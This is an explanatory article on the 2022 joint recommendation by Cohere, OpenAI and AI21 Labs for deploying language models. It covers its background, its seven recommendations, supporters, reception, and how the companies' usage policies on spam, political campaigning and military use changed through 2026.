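# The 2022 joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs on deploying language models

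## Commercial language models and the release debate in mid-2022

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to large language models, published the Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment, a short list of recommendations for others who built or offered such models. In the introduction to *Best practices for deploying language models*, the companies wrote that the advice came from their experience of selling models over the internet, and that they hoped it would also help organizations that released models in other ways. This was ambitious because developers in mid-2022 disagreed about whether, and how far, to let outsiders use their models.

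### How the models work and who controls them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict language, which also lets it produce language. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) describes the training. The program receives random snippets of text and guesses the next word of each from the words before it. To guess well, it must learn grammar and which words tend to go together. Most of the text comes from websites, and there is too much of it to check by hand. The filtered data for GPT-3, the model OpenAI began selling in 2020, came to more than 570 gigabytes. Training produces a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model predicts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. When a user types some text, called the prompt, the model continues it with whatever its training makes likely,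 which can still be false or offensive.

A company can let others use a language model without handing it over by offering access through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the provider's computers, and the customer's software sends it prompts over the internet and gets text back. The provider can therefore log or filter every request, cap the amount of text a customer generates, or close the account. When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3 outright: it could withdraw access if a use turned out to be harmful, sales would pay for research, and few organizations could afford to run so large a model themselves. Safety and revenue were both reasons to choose an API, so the choice alone is little evidence of which mattered more.

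With open weights, the developer lets others download the model's weights and run it on their own machines, so it cannot see their requests or cut off their access by closing an account. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, warns that misuse of downloadable models is hard to track and that users can more easily remove safety controls such as content filters. A developer can still attach licence terms or choose who gets the download, but copies can spread beyond those recipients. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Size limited this risk somewhat, since ordinary computers could not run the largest models. Researchers benefit greatly from having the weights because they can, for example, invent new ways of training a model further, which an API does not allow. A company can also use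 both approaches, as Cohere now does by offering some models with open weights alongside its API.

An API lets a provider control how its model is used, but the provider still has to exercise that control. Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Turing in a Box*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that OpenAI then took anywhere from five days to six months to approve developers and required them to have a good use case. They also found other sellers of AI services that gave instant access to anyone who signed up, without even verifying an email address.

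*Learning from human feedback* is a further round of training in which people judge a model's answers, for instance by picking the better of two, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist interviewed on the CS224U Podcast (2022) eleven days after the statement, said the method had made OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-3 much better. He added that it costs more, because somebody has to collect the judgments, and doubted how far it could improve truthfulness and safety, since the model produces a new bad behaviour when the developer corrects an old one.

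A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model, stating its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. OpenAI had one for GPT-3 by September 2020. Cohere gave similar information in its documentation. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021), the company admitted there that its models could produce toxic output 5 to 6 times in every 1,000 generations on prompts about people, occupations and political or religious ideologies, and that they discussed men twice as much as women.

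*Usage rules* are a provider's published list of what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI's November 2021 list banned nine categories of content, including hate, spam, political campaigning and malware (OpenAI, 2021).

### What the three companies sold

OpenAI opened its API, its first commercial product, on 11 June 2020 as a private beta with a waitlist. Three months later OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Use of the API grew quickly despite the waitlist. In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, crediting progress on its safeguards, but continued to review applications before they went live.

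In August 2021 AI21 Labs, a company in Tel Aviv, released a competitor to GPT-3 called Jurassic-1 Jumbo through its developer platform, AI21 Studio. The model had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Anyone could sign up and start immediately, within a cap on how much text they could generate. Developers who wanted to serve the public at scale had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 staff reviewed each application by hand. In its press release, AI21 promoted the open access as "unlike OpenAI's GPT-3" and promised measures against the harms that had "plagued others". OpenAI removed its own waitlist about three months later.

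Cohere, based in Toronto, launched publicly in May 2021 and made its platform generally available on 15 November 2021, three days before OpenAI removed its waitlist. It sold models that generated text and models that analysed text for uses such as search and sentiment analysis. Customers paid by the character and could lose access if they broke the usage guidelines. Cohere's largest model was much smaller than its rivals' largest models. Stanford CRFM lists the version of 9 June 2022 at 52.4 billion parameters in the documentation of its model-testing project.

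None of the three was a big company. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had around 300 staff in January 2023 and, citing internal documents, that it expected to take in just under $30 million in 2022 and lose $544.5 million. AI21 Labs had 120 employees in July 2022 and had raised $118 million in total, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua's AI21 Labs raises $64 million for natural language processing platform*. For Cohere, Hemmadi (2022), in *Toronto AI startup Cohere raises US$125M Series B led by Tiger Global*, found 60 employees on LinkedIn in February 2022. BetaKit's *Cohere closes $125 million USD Series B round led by Tiger Global* reports that it had raised more than $170 million in total and that its headcount had doubled in eight months. The headcounts come from different months at fast-growing firms, so they support little more than a ranking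 by size, but they suggest that each company had few people to review applications and watch for misuse as well as build and sell the models.

### Who released what

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published on 17 May 2022, two weeks before the statement, set out where the main developers stood. Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford scholars wrote the post for the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). "Foundation model" is the center's term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and LLMs are the best-known kind. The post covers access for outside researchers, not commercial products.

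EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience favoured broad release. EleutherAI, a decentralized collective of researchers, had published its models together with the training data. Meta had just released OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers under the lead of the company Hugging Face, was developing a 176-billion-parameter model called BLOOM in the open. (Both OPT-175B and BLOOM came with licences that restrict their use.)

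OpenAI argued for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and studies the effects in between. It had done this in 2019 with GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months. It offered its newer models to the public only through an API. Microsoft also offered an API, but only to a restricted group of academics. Google and DeepMind were the most closed, having published only papers on their largest models, PaLM and Gopher.

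Liang and colleagues point out that a rich enough organization might rebuild a model from a paper alone if the description were detailed enough. In practice, papers leave out too much for that.

The CRFM post argues for openness on the grounds that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any one organization to foresee the risks, so outsiders from many disciplines and backgrounds need to examine it. Solaiman also worries that if only a few rich companies can build and study these systems, those companies will set the direction of the field. But a single careless release can do a lot of harm. Liang and colleagues accepted that one might judge the models of 2022 too weak to justify tight limits, but thought that uncertainty about later models called for caution anyway. They did not say which developer was right, but they objected to each one deciding alone and proposed a review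 board to advise on requests for access.

Solaiman charted language model releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers limited access more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly released fairly openly, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman acknowledges that greater risk may explain some of this, but commercial interest would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the chart. The statement's three signatories fell between open and closed release, since developers could start using their models within minutes but could not download them.

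### The harms under discussion

By mid-2022, people debating the release of language models could cite actual cases, including one of spam. In October 2020, a bot running on GPT-3 posed as a human on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users, and posted about once a minute. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that it had done this for more than a week when a writer, Philip Winston, recognised the style. OpenAI was still admitting customers by application only, but this control had not prevented the spam.

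Influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to shift public opinion, worried governments more. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had GPT-3 write short messages on political questions. Their 2021 study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, reports that the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled among those who read five of these messages. How much a doubling matters depends on how small the share was to begin with, and a survey answer is not the same as a settled belief. The researchers had also picked out the best messages themselves. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help the staff of a disinformation campaign produce far more material, without replacing all of them.

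The standard example of biased text came from Abid and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and got 66 violent continuations. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any word from a list. This was a crude measure, since the list included "shot", which can also mean a drink. But only about 13 to 15% of continuations about Christians counted as violent by the same measure, so its crudeness cannot explain a gap of that size.

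Later work suggests that further training hid part of the problem. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent continuations in InstructGPT, a successor that OpenAI had further trained to reduce biased and toxic output. When they replaced the names of the religions with common first names associated with them, the rate of violent continuations rose several-fold and an anti-Muslim bias reappeared. The later ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt. Percy Liang had feared a similar result from correcting models one behaviour at a time.

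Language models could also produce more mundane falsehoods. When Lim and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could write convincing phishing emails, they asked it for a message from a human resources department. It produced a fluent one with a realistic link to a web page that did not exist and a deadline in September 2018, years in the past.

Insecure code came up because OpenAI had also trained a version of GPT-3 on software. This model, Codex, powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. For *Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot complete them in 1,689 ways. About 40% of the results were vulnerable to attack, including a login page that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The researchers had picked situations in which a naive answer would be unsafe, so 40% is not the rate for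 everyday programming. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a study closer to ordinary use, which examined Copilot code from real GitHub projects and found security problems in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets. According to the review, newer versions of Copilot had improved but still produced insecure code.

In the June 2022 interview, Percy Liang nevertheless counted Copilot among the safer uses of a language model, because a programmer is there to read its suggestions. But he thought open-ended chatbots were nowhere near ready for wide deployment. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days.

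## What the statement says and who supported it

The signed document has fewer than 500 words. The copy on OpenAI's servers names only the three signatories. All three companies also posted the text on their websites. The pages at OpenAI and AI21 Labs add an introduction, quotations from five other organizations, and an email address for anyone who wanted to take part.

### The seven recommendations

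The document has three headings. The first, "Prohibit misuse", is about customers who put a model to harmful use, and it contains two recommendations for providers:

- Publish usage rules that ban material harm such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (passing off an organized campaign as spontaneous public opinion), name the areas that need extra scrutiny, and forbid unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics.
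- Build systems to enforce those rules, for instance with caps on use, content filters, approval of applications before they go live, and monitoring for unusual activity.

"Mitigate unintentional harm" is about damage that neither the provider nor the customer wants:

- Reduce harmful behaviour in the model through thorough testing, less biased training text, and techniques such as learning from human feedback.
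- Document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and add safety advice for particular models and uses.

The last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", is about the people who make the models and those affected by them:

- Build teams with diverse backgrounds and ask widely for input, because a model may otherwise reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups.
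- Publish lessons about safety and misuse so that other providers can apply them and improve on them.
- Treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including staff at outside vendors, for example by letting people who label text opt out of a given task.

Much of this describes what sellers of API access were already doing, such as reviewing customers' applications. In its advice on documentation, the statement acknowledges that prevention cannot always remove the risk of unintended harm. Customers therefore need to know what can go wrong and do part of the work of avoiding harm.

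The companies called the practices preliminary on the web pages, and in the signed text they described publication as a first step. Although their experience was with APIs, they hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including for open-sourcing and use within a company. They expected the recommendations to change significantly because the commercial uses of LLMs were so new, and promised to update them with the wider community.

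That promise is the document's only firm commitment, and the rest is advice to providers in general. The signatories presumably meant to include themselves, but they never say that they follow all seven recommendations or that they will.

### What the text leaves out

The statement contains no metrics or numerical limits. It calls for "comprehensive" evaluation of models without naming a test or a score, and it suggests caps on use without giving a number. It says providers should have "high standards" for working conditions and hold their vendors to "well-specified standards", but the only standard the companies specify is the right to opt out of a task. It does not mention pay, hours or psychological support.

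The wording is also loose enough that a provider would find it hard to break a recommendation. Enforcement "may include" the listed tools, so a provider could use one, ignore the others and still comply. The companies recommend that providers publish lessons, but don't require them to report particular incidents or to report at set intervals. They also set no deadlines and name no one to check what providers do.

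The statement's most serious omission is a rule on when not to deploy a model. A provider could test a model, improve it as much as it could, document the remaining serious faults, and then sell it without violating any of the seven recommendations.

The statement also does not address privacy, even though it recommends monitoring. Percy Liang, the director of Stanford's CRFM, pointed out on the CS224U Podcast that a provider has to log some data about how its customers use the model to detect misuse. The companies set no limit on what a provider may log or how long it may keep the records. They also discuss training text only as a possible source of bias, and do not address whether the people who wrote it had agreed to its use. Liang thought that no large language model could meet a consent requirement, since developers had no practical way to ask everyone who wrote a web page.

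The statement does not mention outside audits either. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts about 50 practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, and 98% of respondents agreed that such companies should have third parties audit their models. The researchers chose the experts for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the figure does not represent the whole field. It suggests that, within a year of the statement, people working on the subject considered outside checks an obvious part of good practice.

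### The supporters and their wording

The page that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published includes five supportive quotations from three AI developers (Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) and two university research centres (CSET and CRFM). The five organisations praise different things, and some are much more reserved than others.

Anthropic wrote that LLMs have significant safety problems that still need work, and called the practices an important step in minimizing harm. Of the three developers, it praised the practices themselves most clearly, but it did not say that it would use them.

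Google's quotation is narrower. Google affirmed the importance of analysing models and training data to reduce harm, bias and misrepresentation, which covers part of the advice on unintentional harm, but did not mention usage rules, enforcement or the treatment of workers. It also praised a thoughtful step taken by "these AI providers", wording that does not include Google among them.

Microsoft came closest to accepting an obligation when it wrote that "we must continue to collaborate as an industry" and share best practices. But this meant sharing good practices in general, and its only comment on the statement itself was that it welcomed "this and other efforts".

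CSET used nearly the same phrase. John Bansemer, the director of its CyberAI Project, welcomed "these and other efforts" to reduce harm and to show users where they need to take extra care, and called the principles an important contribution to the global conversation. CSET, which as a research center had little to adopt itself, posted a brief notice on its website saying that it "shows support" for the statement and directing readers to the press coverage.

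Percy Liang's quotation for CRFM is the most reserved of the five. Liang commended the companies for a first step towards high-level principles "from the perspective of model developers", but added that much work remained and asked for more voices from academia, industry and civil society. He ended by saying that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. Three companies that sell language models had written the statement themselves, so Liang was politely objecting to it on their own web page.

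The signatories had hoped that other providers would "adopt" the principles, but none of the five quotations contains that word or an equivalent promise. This is normal for a launch announcement, but it means the quotations do not show that Anthropic, Google or Microsoft accepted the recommendations. People also readily agree with lists of this kind. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents on average agreed with all 50 proposed practices, and those who worked at AI companies agreed more strongly than the academics did (1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2). Company staff may have agreed more strongly because their employers already followed some of the practices, but the survey did not measure this.

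The list of supporters seems to have grown after the launch. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on the statement the next day and named four supporters: Anthropic, CSET, Google Cloud Platform and CRFM. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, reposted Cohere's announcement the same week with an editor's note that also listed Microsoft. The note mentions the VentureBeat article, so the note must have come later. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft's quotation arrived after the launch, or at least after the companies had briefed the press.

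That is only an inference. VentureBeat may have overlooked a name, and neither account says when Microsoft agreed or gives a reason for any delay. OpenAI's page is dated 2 June and has no note of later changes, so it does not show whether Microsoft was added later. A late addition would not have affected the signed document, which names no supporters.

### Reception in the press and at Stanford

VentureBeat wrote that the statement might be a first step towards industry-wide practices, and that the support from other developers might indicate an emerging consensus. But it called the recommendations "rather abstract" and said there was no real way to enforce them, even on the companies that had signed. It expected the advice on working with stakeholders to be the hardest to follow, citing the dismissal of the former heads of the AI ethics team at Google, one of the statement's supporters.

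The article also suggested that the statement could be a way of preparing for the European Union's AI Act through "soft compliance". The Act was still being drafted, and VentureBeat expected it to influence companies worldwide from around 2025, as the EU's data protection law had done after 2018. Providers of LLMs probably knew this. The guess is plausible, but the article offers no evidence from inside the companies, and the statement does not mention EU law.

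The AI Act, which came later, partly fits the guess. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage rules, though it does not require them to enforce the rules or ban any particular use. But OpenAI already had a list of banned content by November 2021, so European regulation isn't needed to explain why the statement recommends publishing such rules.

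Percy Liang discussed the statement with representatives of all three companies in a live audio discussion on Twitter Spaces. There was time for only one audience question, so it did not become much of a public debate. On the CS224U Podcast of 13 June 2022, Liang called the statement well-intentioned and "an opening move", but said it lacked details and that not much had happened since.

Liang wanted to add targets with dates, like the pledges countries make on carbon emissions, and a condition that companies could release a model only if it passed certain safety standards. Liang said such conditions were normal in other industries, but nothing like them existed for LLMs.

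Chris Potts, the podcast's host, was more concerned with who is liable when something goes wrong. If a customer's product, built on a language model, sends out something hateful that the customer never intended, the provider can argue that its model met every requirement and that the customer must have misused it. The customer can answer that the provider sold a faulty product without testing it enough. The seven recommendations do not settle this dispute. Potts thought that guidelines were unenforceable and that contracts between providers and customers would decide such cases. He also asked who would judge whether a given message was spam. Liang saw a difficulty with contracts too, because their terms would have to be specific enough to verify, and people can use a language model for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

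Potts (2022), in *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years*, a blog post about the episode, wrote that they both considered the statement a step in the right direction. The post also listed open questions: who decides what counts as misuse, who is responsible when a model causes harm, and what legal arrangements will develop around the technology.

### The case for a modest first step

The statement's vagueness can reasonably be defended, because in June 2022 nobody had a safety test good enough to serve as a condition for release. Liang, who wanted such a condition, was then leading work on a large set of tests for language models. But Liang said on the CS224U Podcast that good results would not certify a model, and that the project offered little guidance on how developers should use the results when deciding on a release.

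One reason is that the risk depends on the product as well as the model. Potts compared the problem to judging whether a truck is safe without knowing what it is for, and Liang agreed that it matters whether the driver will be in snow or on a steep hill. Tests also lose their value once companies start working to improve their scores. More than a year after the statement, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on government regulation of the most capable models, still found no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods to put safety standards into practice. Any threshold the three companies set in 2022 would have been more or less arbitrary.

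Competition is another reason to start small. A provider with strict controls can lose customers, and the controls achieve little if people with bad intentions can move to a provider with looser ones. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of AI-written propaganda, describes this as a collective action problem, because the best result requires all providers to impose controls but each has an incentive not to. An agreement among direct competitors is the right kind of response, and they may find it easier to agree on general wording. Potts also thought it might be good that the companies were setting guidelines while they were still small.

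These arguments explain the missing safety threshold better than the other omissions. Even without better tests, the companies could have set a date for the first revision, promised a yearly count of the customers they had cut off, or let an outsider check whether they followed their own advice. The argument from competition is even a reason to include outside checks, because if each provider has a reason to hold back, any of them could do so unnoticed under an agreement that nobody checks.

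Liang's quotation points to one way of involving outsiders, the review board that Liang and colleagues had proposed in May. Its members would come from universities, companies and civil society. Researchers would submit a short proposal for access to a model, at least three members, including the model's developer, would review it, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, but any departure from the board's advice would be public. The board would cover only research access, so it would not have provided the missing check on commercial deployment.

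### The missing update and later citations

The promised update does not seem to have appeared. On 30 August 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the statement's June 2022 text. By April 2025, AI21's website had a shorter version that still included the promise to update the recommendations but not the recommendations themselves.

The companies may have discussed changes in private, and later joint commitments may have made a revision seem unnecessary. But they had expected significant changes, and ChatGPT's release less than six months later greatly altered how people used language models. Slator had noticed the promise at the time and wrote in *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), an otherwise neutral summary for the translation industry, that the companies would update the list continually.

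Researchers have continued to cite the original text, usually in a sentence or two. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), a guide to managing catastrophic risks from AI, listed the statement among its references the same month the statement came out. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* credited the three companies with beginning to articulate norms on access to language models, but added that it was too early to tell how "widely adopted, durable, and forceful" the guidelines would prove.

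Two papers from 2023 treat the statement as an early step toward formal standards or regulation. Schuett and colleagues cite it as a case of AI companies proposing best practices. In their simplified account, companies first experiment with ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on those practices, and the standards finally become law. They wrote in May 2023 that best practices for companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, including OpenAI, had not yet emerged. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists the statement among examples of practices that developers can try and that might become standards. It also argues that self-regulation often provides a basis for other kinds of regulation but would probably not be enough for the most capable models.

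Other authors emphasise the part of the statement that suits their subject. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a study of how much developers disclose, presents it as a call by developers for greater transparency. The statement does not use the word "transparency", but the description fits its advice to publish usage rules and document weaknesses. It fits the advice on enforcement and working conditions less well. Klyman quotes the recommendation on usage rules as a sign that norms had begun to emerge. These citations show that researchers found the statement useful as an example, but not that any provider changed its behaviour because of it.

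### When a practice counts as visibly followed

The statement includes no measures of compliance, so judging the three companies requires a separate test. Here, a company has visibly followed a recommendation if public evidence shows that it did what the recommendation describes. The evidence can be a published policy, a model's documentation, a product release or an outside study. The company's reasons do not matter, so a provider that filters harmful text because a large customer insists on it still counts as following a recommendation to filter such text.

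The dates often show whether the statement caused a practice. The signatories recommend publishing lessons about safety and misuse, and OpenAI did this in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a post written to help other developers. OpenAI published it on 3 March 2022, three months before the statement. The post is evidence that OpenAI publicly acted in line with that advice, but the statement cannot have been the reason. The same will be true of many practices, since the companies based their recommendations on experience they already had.

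The statement might have influenced practices that began after 2 June 2022, but new laws, customers' demands or bad publicity could equally explain them. A company may also review applications or protect its data workers without publishing anything about it, so a lack of public evidence does not show that the company lacks the practice.

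## What customers may not do with the models

The joint statement's first recommendation is that providers publish rules against harmful and high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs have all followed it by publishing rules that prohibit most of these uses. But the rules differ enough that one company could ban a product that another would allow under a few conditions.

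### How the rules bind a customer

Usage rules bind customers through a contract. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), a developer who signs up agrees to the terms, and the terms incorporate the usage policies, so breaking a usage rule also breaks the contract. A model card, as Klyman points out, is not an enforceable contract. (Developers who let others download their models usually put the rules in a licence.)

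People who use a developer's product have usually signed no agreement with the company that made the model. Cohere's current policy addresses this by requiring developers to hold their own users to substantially similar rules. This passes responsibility on to developers and their users, which Klyman considers a main effect of such policies. Those users are often poorly placed to take it on. A rule against self-harm content makes sense for someone who spreads such content on purpose, but much less for a vulnerable person who turns to a chatbot. Individuals also have to accept the published terms, while business customers may be able to negotiate looser ones.

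### The three companies' rules compared

The available texts come from different years. AI21's *Usage Guidelines* and Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* are both undated. Klyman quoted AI21's in a survey last updated in April 2024, and Cohere's predate the usage policy that Cohere last updated on 21 November 2024. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026.

| | AI21 (undated) | Cohere (older) | Cohere (2024) | OpenAI (2026) |
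|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and fraud | Banned | Banned, with short definitions | Banned, along with phishing | Banned, along with scams and impersonation |
| Political persuasion | No specific ban | Any attempt to influence political decisions or opinions banned | Propaganda and manipulation of public opinion banned | Campaigning and lobbying banned |
| Protected characteristics | No classifying or profiling by them | Same, and no inferring them from text | No inferring them from biometric data | No classifying by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes |
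| Automated decisions about people | Banned if they cause harm based on protected characteristics | Banned without a human in the loop | Banned in fields such as housing and employment | Banned in 12 areas without human review |
| Telling people that text is machine-made | First human reader must not be misled | Required of every application | Required of public-facing applications that interact with people | No general duty in the usage policies |

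All four texts ban spam, but only Cohere's older guidelines define it, as unsolicited email and messages or attempts to manipulate search engines. None of the four uses the word "astroturfing", although the three companies used it in their joint statement. Cohere's older guidelines did describe the practice as one person using generated text under many identities that appear independent. Cohere's 2024 policy dropped that description and instead bans fake reviews and similar content.

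Cohere's rule on protected characteristics also became narrower. The older guidelines barred applications that inferred a person's race or religion from text written by or about them. Cohere's 2024 policy bans illegal profiling in general, but it mentions inferring protected characteristics only from biometric data, such as images of faces. This narrowing is odd for a company whose models mostly process text. Classifying people by protected characteristics was also the only high-risk use that the signatories named in 2022.

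The companies' rules on automated decisions differ most in cases such as a bank letting a model reject loan applicants with no employee involved. AI21's guidelines allow this unless the rejections depend on protected characteristics. Cohere's 2024 policy bans it, but exempts back-office work such as summarizing documents. OpenAI also bans it unless a person reviews the decisions.

AI21 requires disclosure only to the first person who sees the text. A marketing writer, for example, must know that a machine wrote the draft but may then publish it under their own name. Cohere's older guidelines went further and banned presenting unedited output as human writing.

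### AI21's numerical limits

AI21 does not allow an application to automatically post generated text to a public website or platform where more than 100 people may see it. For example, AI21 allows a bot in a team's seven-person chat channel, but allows a Twitter bot only if a person checks each tweet. A customer service bot may talk to any number of people, as long as it talks to each one separately.

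Once an application has more than 100 users a month, the developer must also give them a way to report harmful text, such as a "flag as inappropriate" button, and respond to the reports. A demo or closed test with fewer users doesn't need one.

The third limit is that the developer, not the user, must supply at least 60 characters of the prompt, or about ten words. AI21 wanted this text to direct the model towards the application's purpose. The rule also makes it harder to resell bare access to the model, though a developer could easily fill the 60 characters with meaningless text.

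These numbers are fairly arbitrary, and a post seen by 90 people can do harm too. But with them, a developer can tell in advance whether a product complies, which isn't possible with a bare ban on "spam". The joint statement could probably have been less vague, since one of its three signatories wrote precise rules for its own customers.

### A political message generator under each set of rules

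Suppose a developer builds a tool for election campaigns. A staff member enters a candidate's positions and a list of voters. The tool sorts the voters into groups, then writes and emails a different message to each group.

AI21's guidelines don't ban political persuasion, so the developer could build much of this. The prompt would need the required 60 characters, and the messages could not contain misinformation. If a staff member reads each message before sending it, that person is the first human reader, and the campaign can present the text as its own. If the tool sends the emails automatically, the voter is the first reader, and the tool must not lead the voter to think a person wrote them. The limit of 100 people probably wouldn't apply, since an inbox is not a public platform, but mass emails to strangers might count as spam. Sorting the voters is a bigger problem because AI21 lists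 political views among the protected characteristics. The tool could group voters by age of car but not by party.

The tool violates Cohere's older guidelines, which prohibit any attempt to influence political decisions or opinions. Taken literally, this rule would also stop someone from using a model to draft a letter to a newspaper about a new bus lane.

The 2024 policy is harder to apply. Cohere put campaigning and lobbying in the heading of the relevant rule, but the text below it bans disinformation, "political propaganda" and attempts to manipulate public opinion. A campaign could argue that truthful messages are none of these. Cohere states in the policy that its descriptions are only illustrative, so it could still refuse.

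OpenAI has the clearest rules on political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They ban messages tailored to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each one, and they ban using the model to decide which voter gets which message. A campaign may still use OpenAI's models to draft a speech for the candidate to deliver, brainstorm slogans or summarize polls.

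OpenAI gives no number for "scaled". A volunteer who wants one email for 30 neighbours therefore has to guess whether it counts as everyday writing, which OpenAI allows, or as a campaign email, which is among its banned examples.

A developer turned away by OpenAI could therefore have taken a modified version of the tool to AI21, at least while AI21 applied these guidelines. The joint recommendation did not prevent this, because the harms it lists do not include political persuasion.

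### How OpenAI's rules changed from 2022 to 2026

The changelog at the bottom of OpenAI's usage policies goes back to February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. In November 2021, OpenAI added its list of banned content, which already included politics, to its existing rules on applications.

The next large change came on 7 June 2022, five days after the joint statement, when OpenAI reorganized the rules into categories of applications with requirements for each. Five days is too short for the statement to have caused the change, although the change fits its advice to name fields for extra scrutiny. In a white paper on the EU's AI Act, written in July 2022 or later, OpenAI said it gave additional scrutiny to proposed applications in "high stakes" fields, including law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services. For example, it would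 not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest text for a job advertisement that a person then checked.

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on content and applications into one policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) banned political campaigning, lobbying, "high risk government decision-making", and tailored legal or financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. It also required chatbots to disclose that they were AI systems. The 2025 and 2026 versions do not contain that general requirement, though OpenAI's other terms may still include something like it.

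The changelog's next entry is from January 2024, but it is missing a March 2023 update that two news outlets reported. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, that update banned campaign material produced in high volumes or aimed at specific demographics, with an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". FiscalNote, a company in Washington, had advertised a political use of ChatGPT. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company’s pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that FiscalNote removed lines from its press release and added a note limiting the use to grassroots advocacy. The company said it had never intended to break the rules.

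Customers were confused too. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user of OpenAI's forum quoted Kim Malfacini, who had helped write the rules, as telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and only "scaled use" was banned. The user pointed out that another OpenAI policy still barred people from publishing any content related to political campaigns.

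#### The January 2024 rewrite

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the whole policy. According to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024), the company split its prohibitions into three lists: universal rules, rules for developers, and rules for the store where users could offer customized versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its changelog that the update made the policies "clearer" and added guidance for specific services.

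That description omits a substantive change. Until then, the policy had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second example. The new policy still banned customers from developing or using weapons, but the old wording had also covered the many military activities that don't directly involve weapons, such as processing procurement orders.

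OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company had changed its policy because it wanted universal principles that people could easily remember, such as not harming others. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update allowed it to discuss such work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, said the new policy put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it disingenuous to support a military's operations while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

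In under three years, OpenAI went from banning military use to approving it case by case. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) addressed the subject again, barring "national security or intelligence purposes" unless OpenAI had reviewed and approved them. The 2026 version extends this rule to law enforcement, and its conditions for approved customers include human judgment over the use of force.

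#### European law and the latest changes

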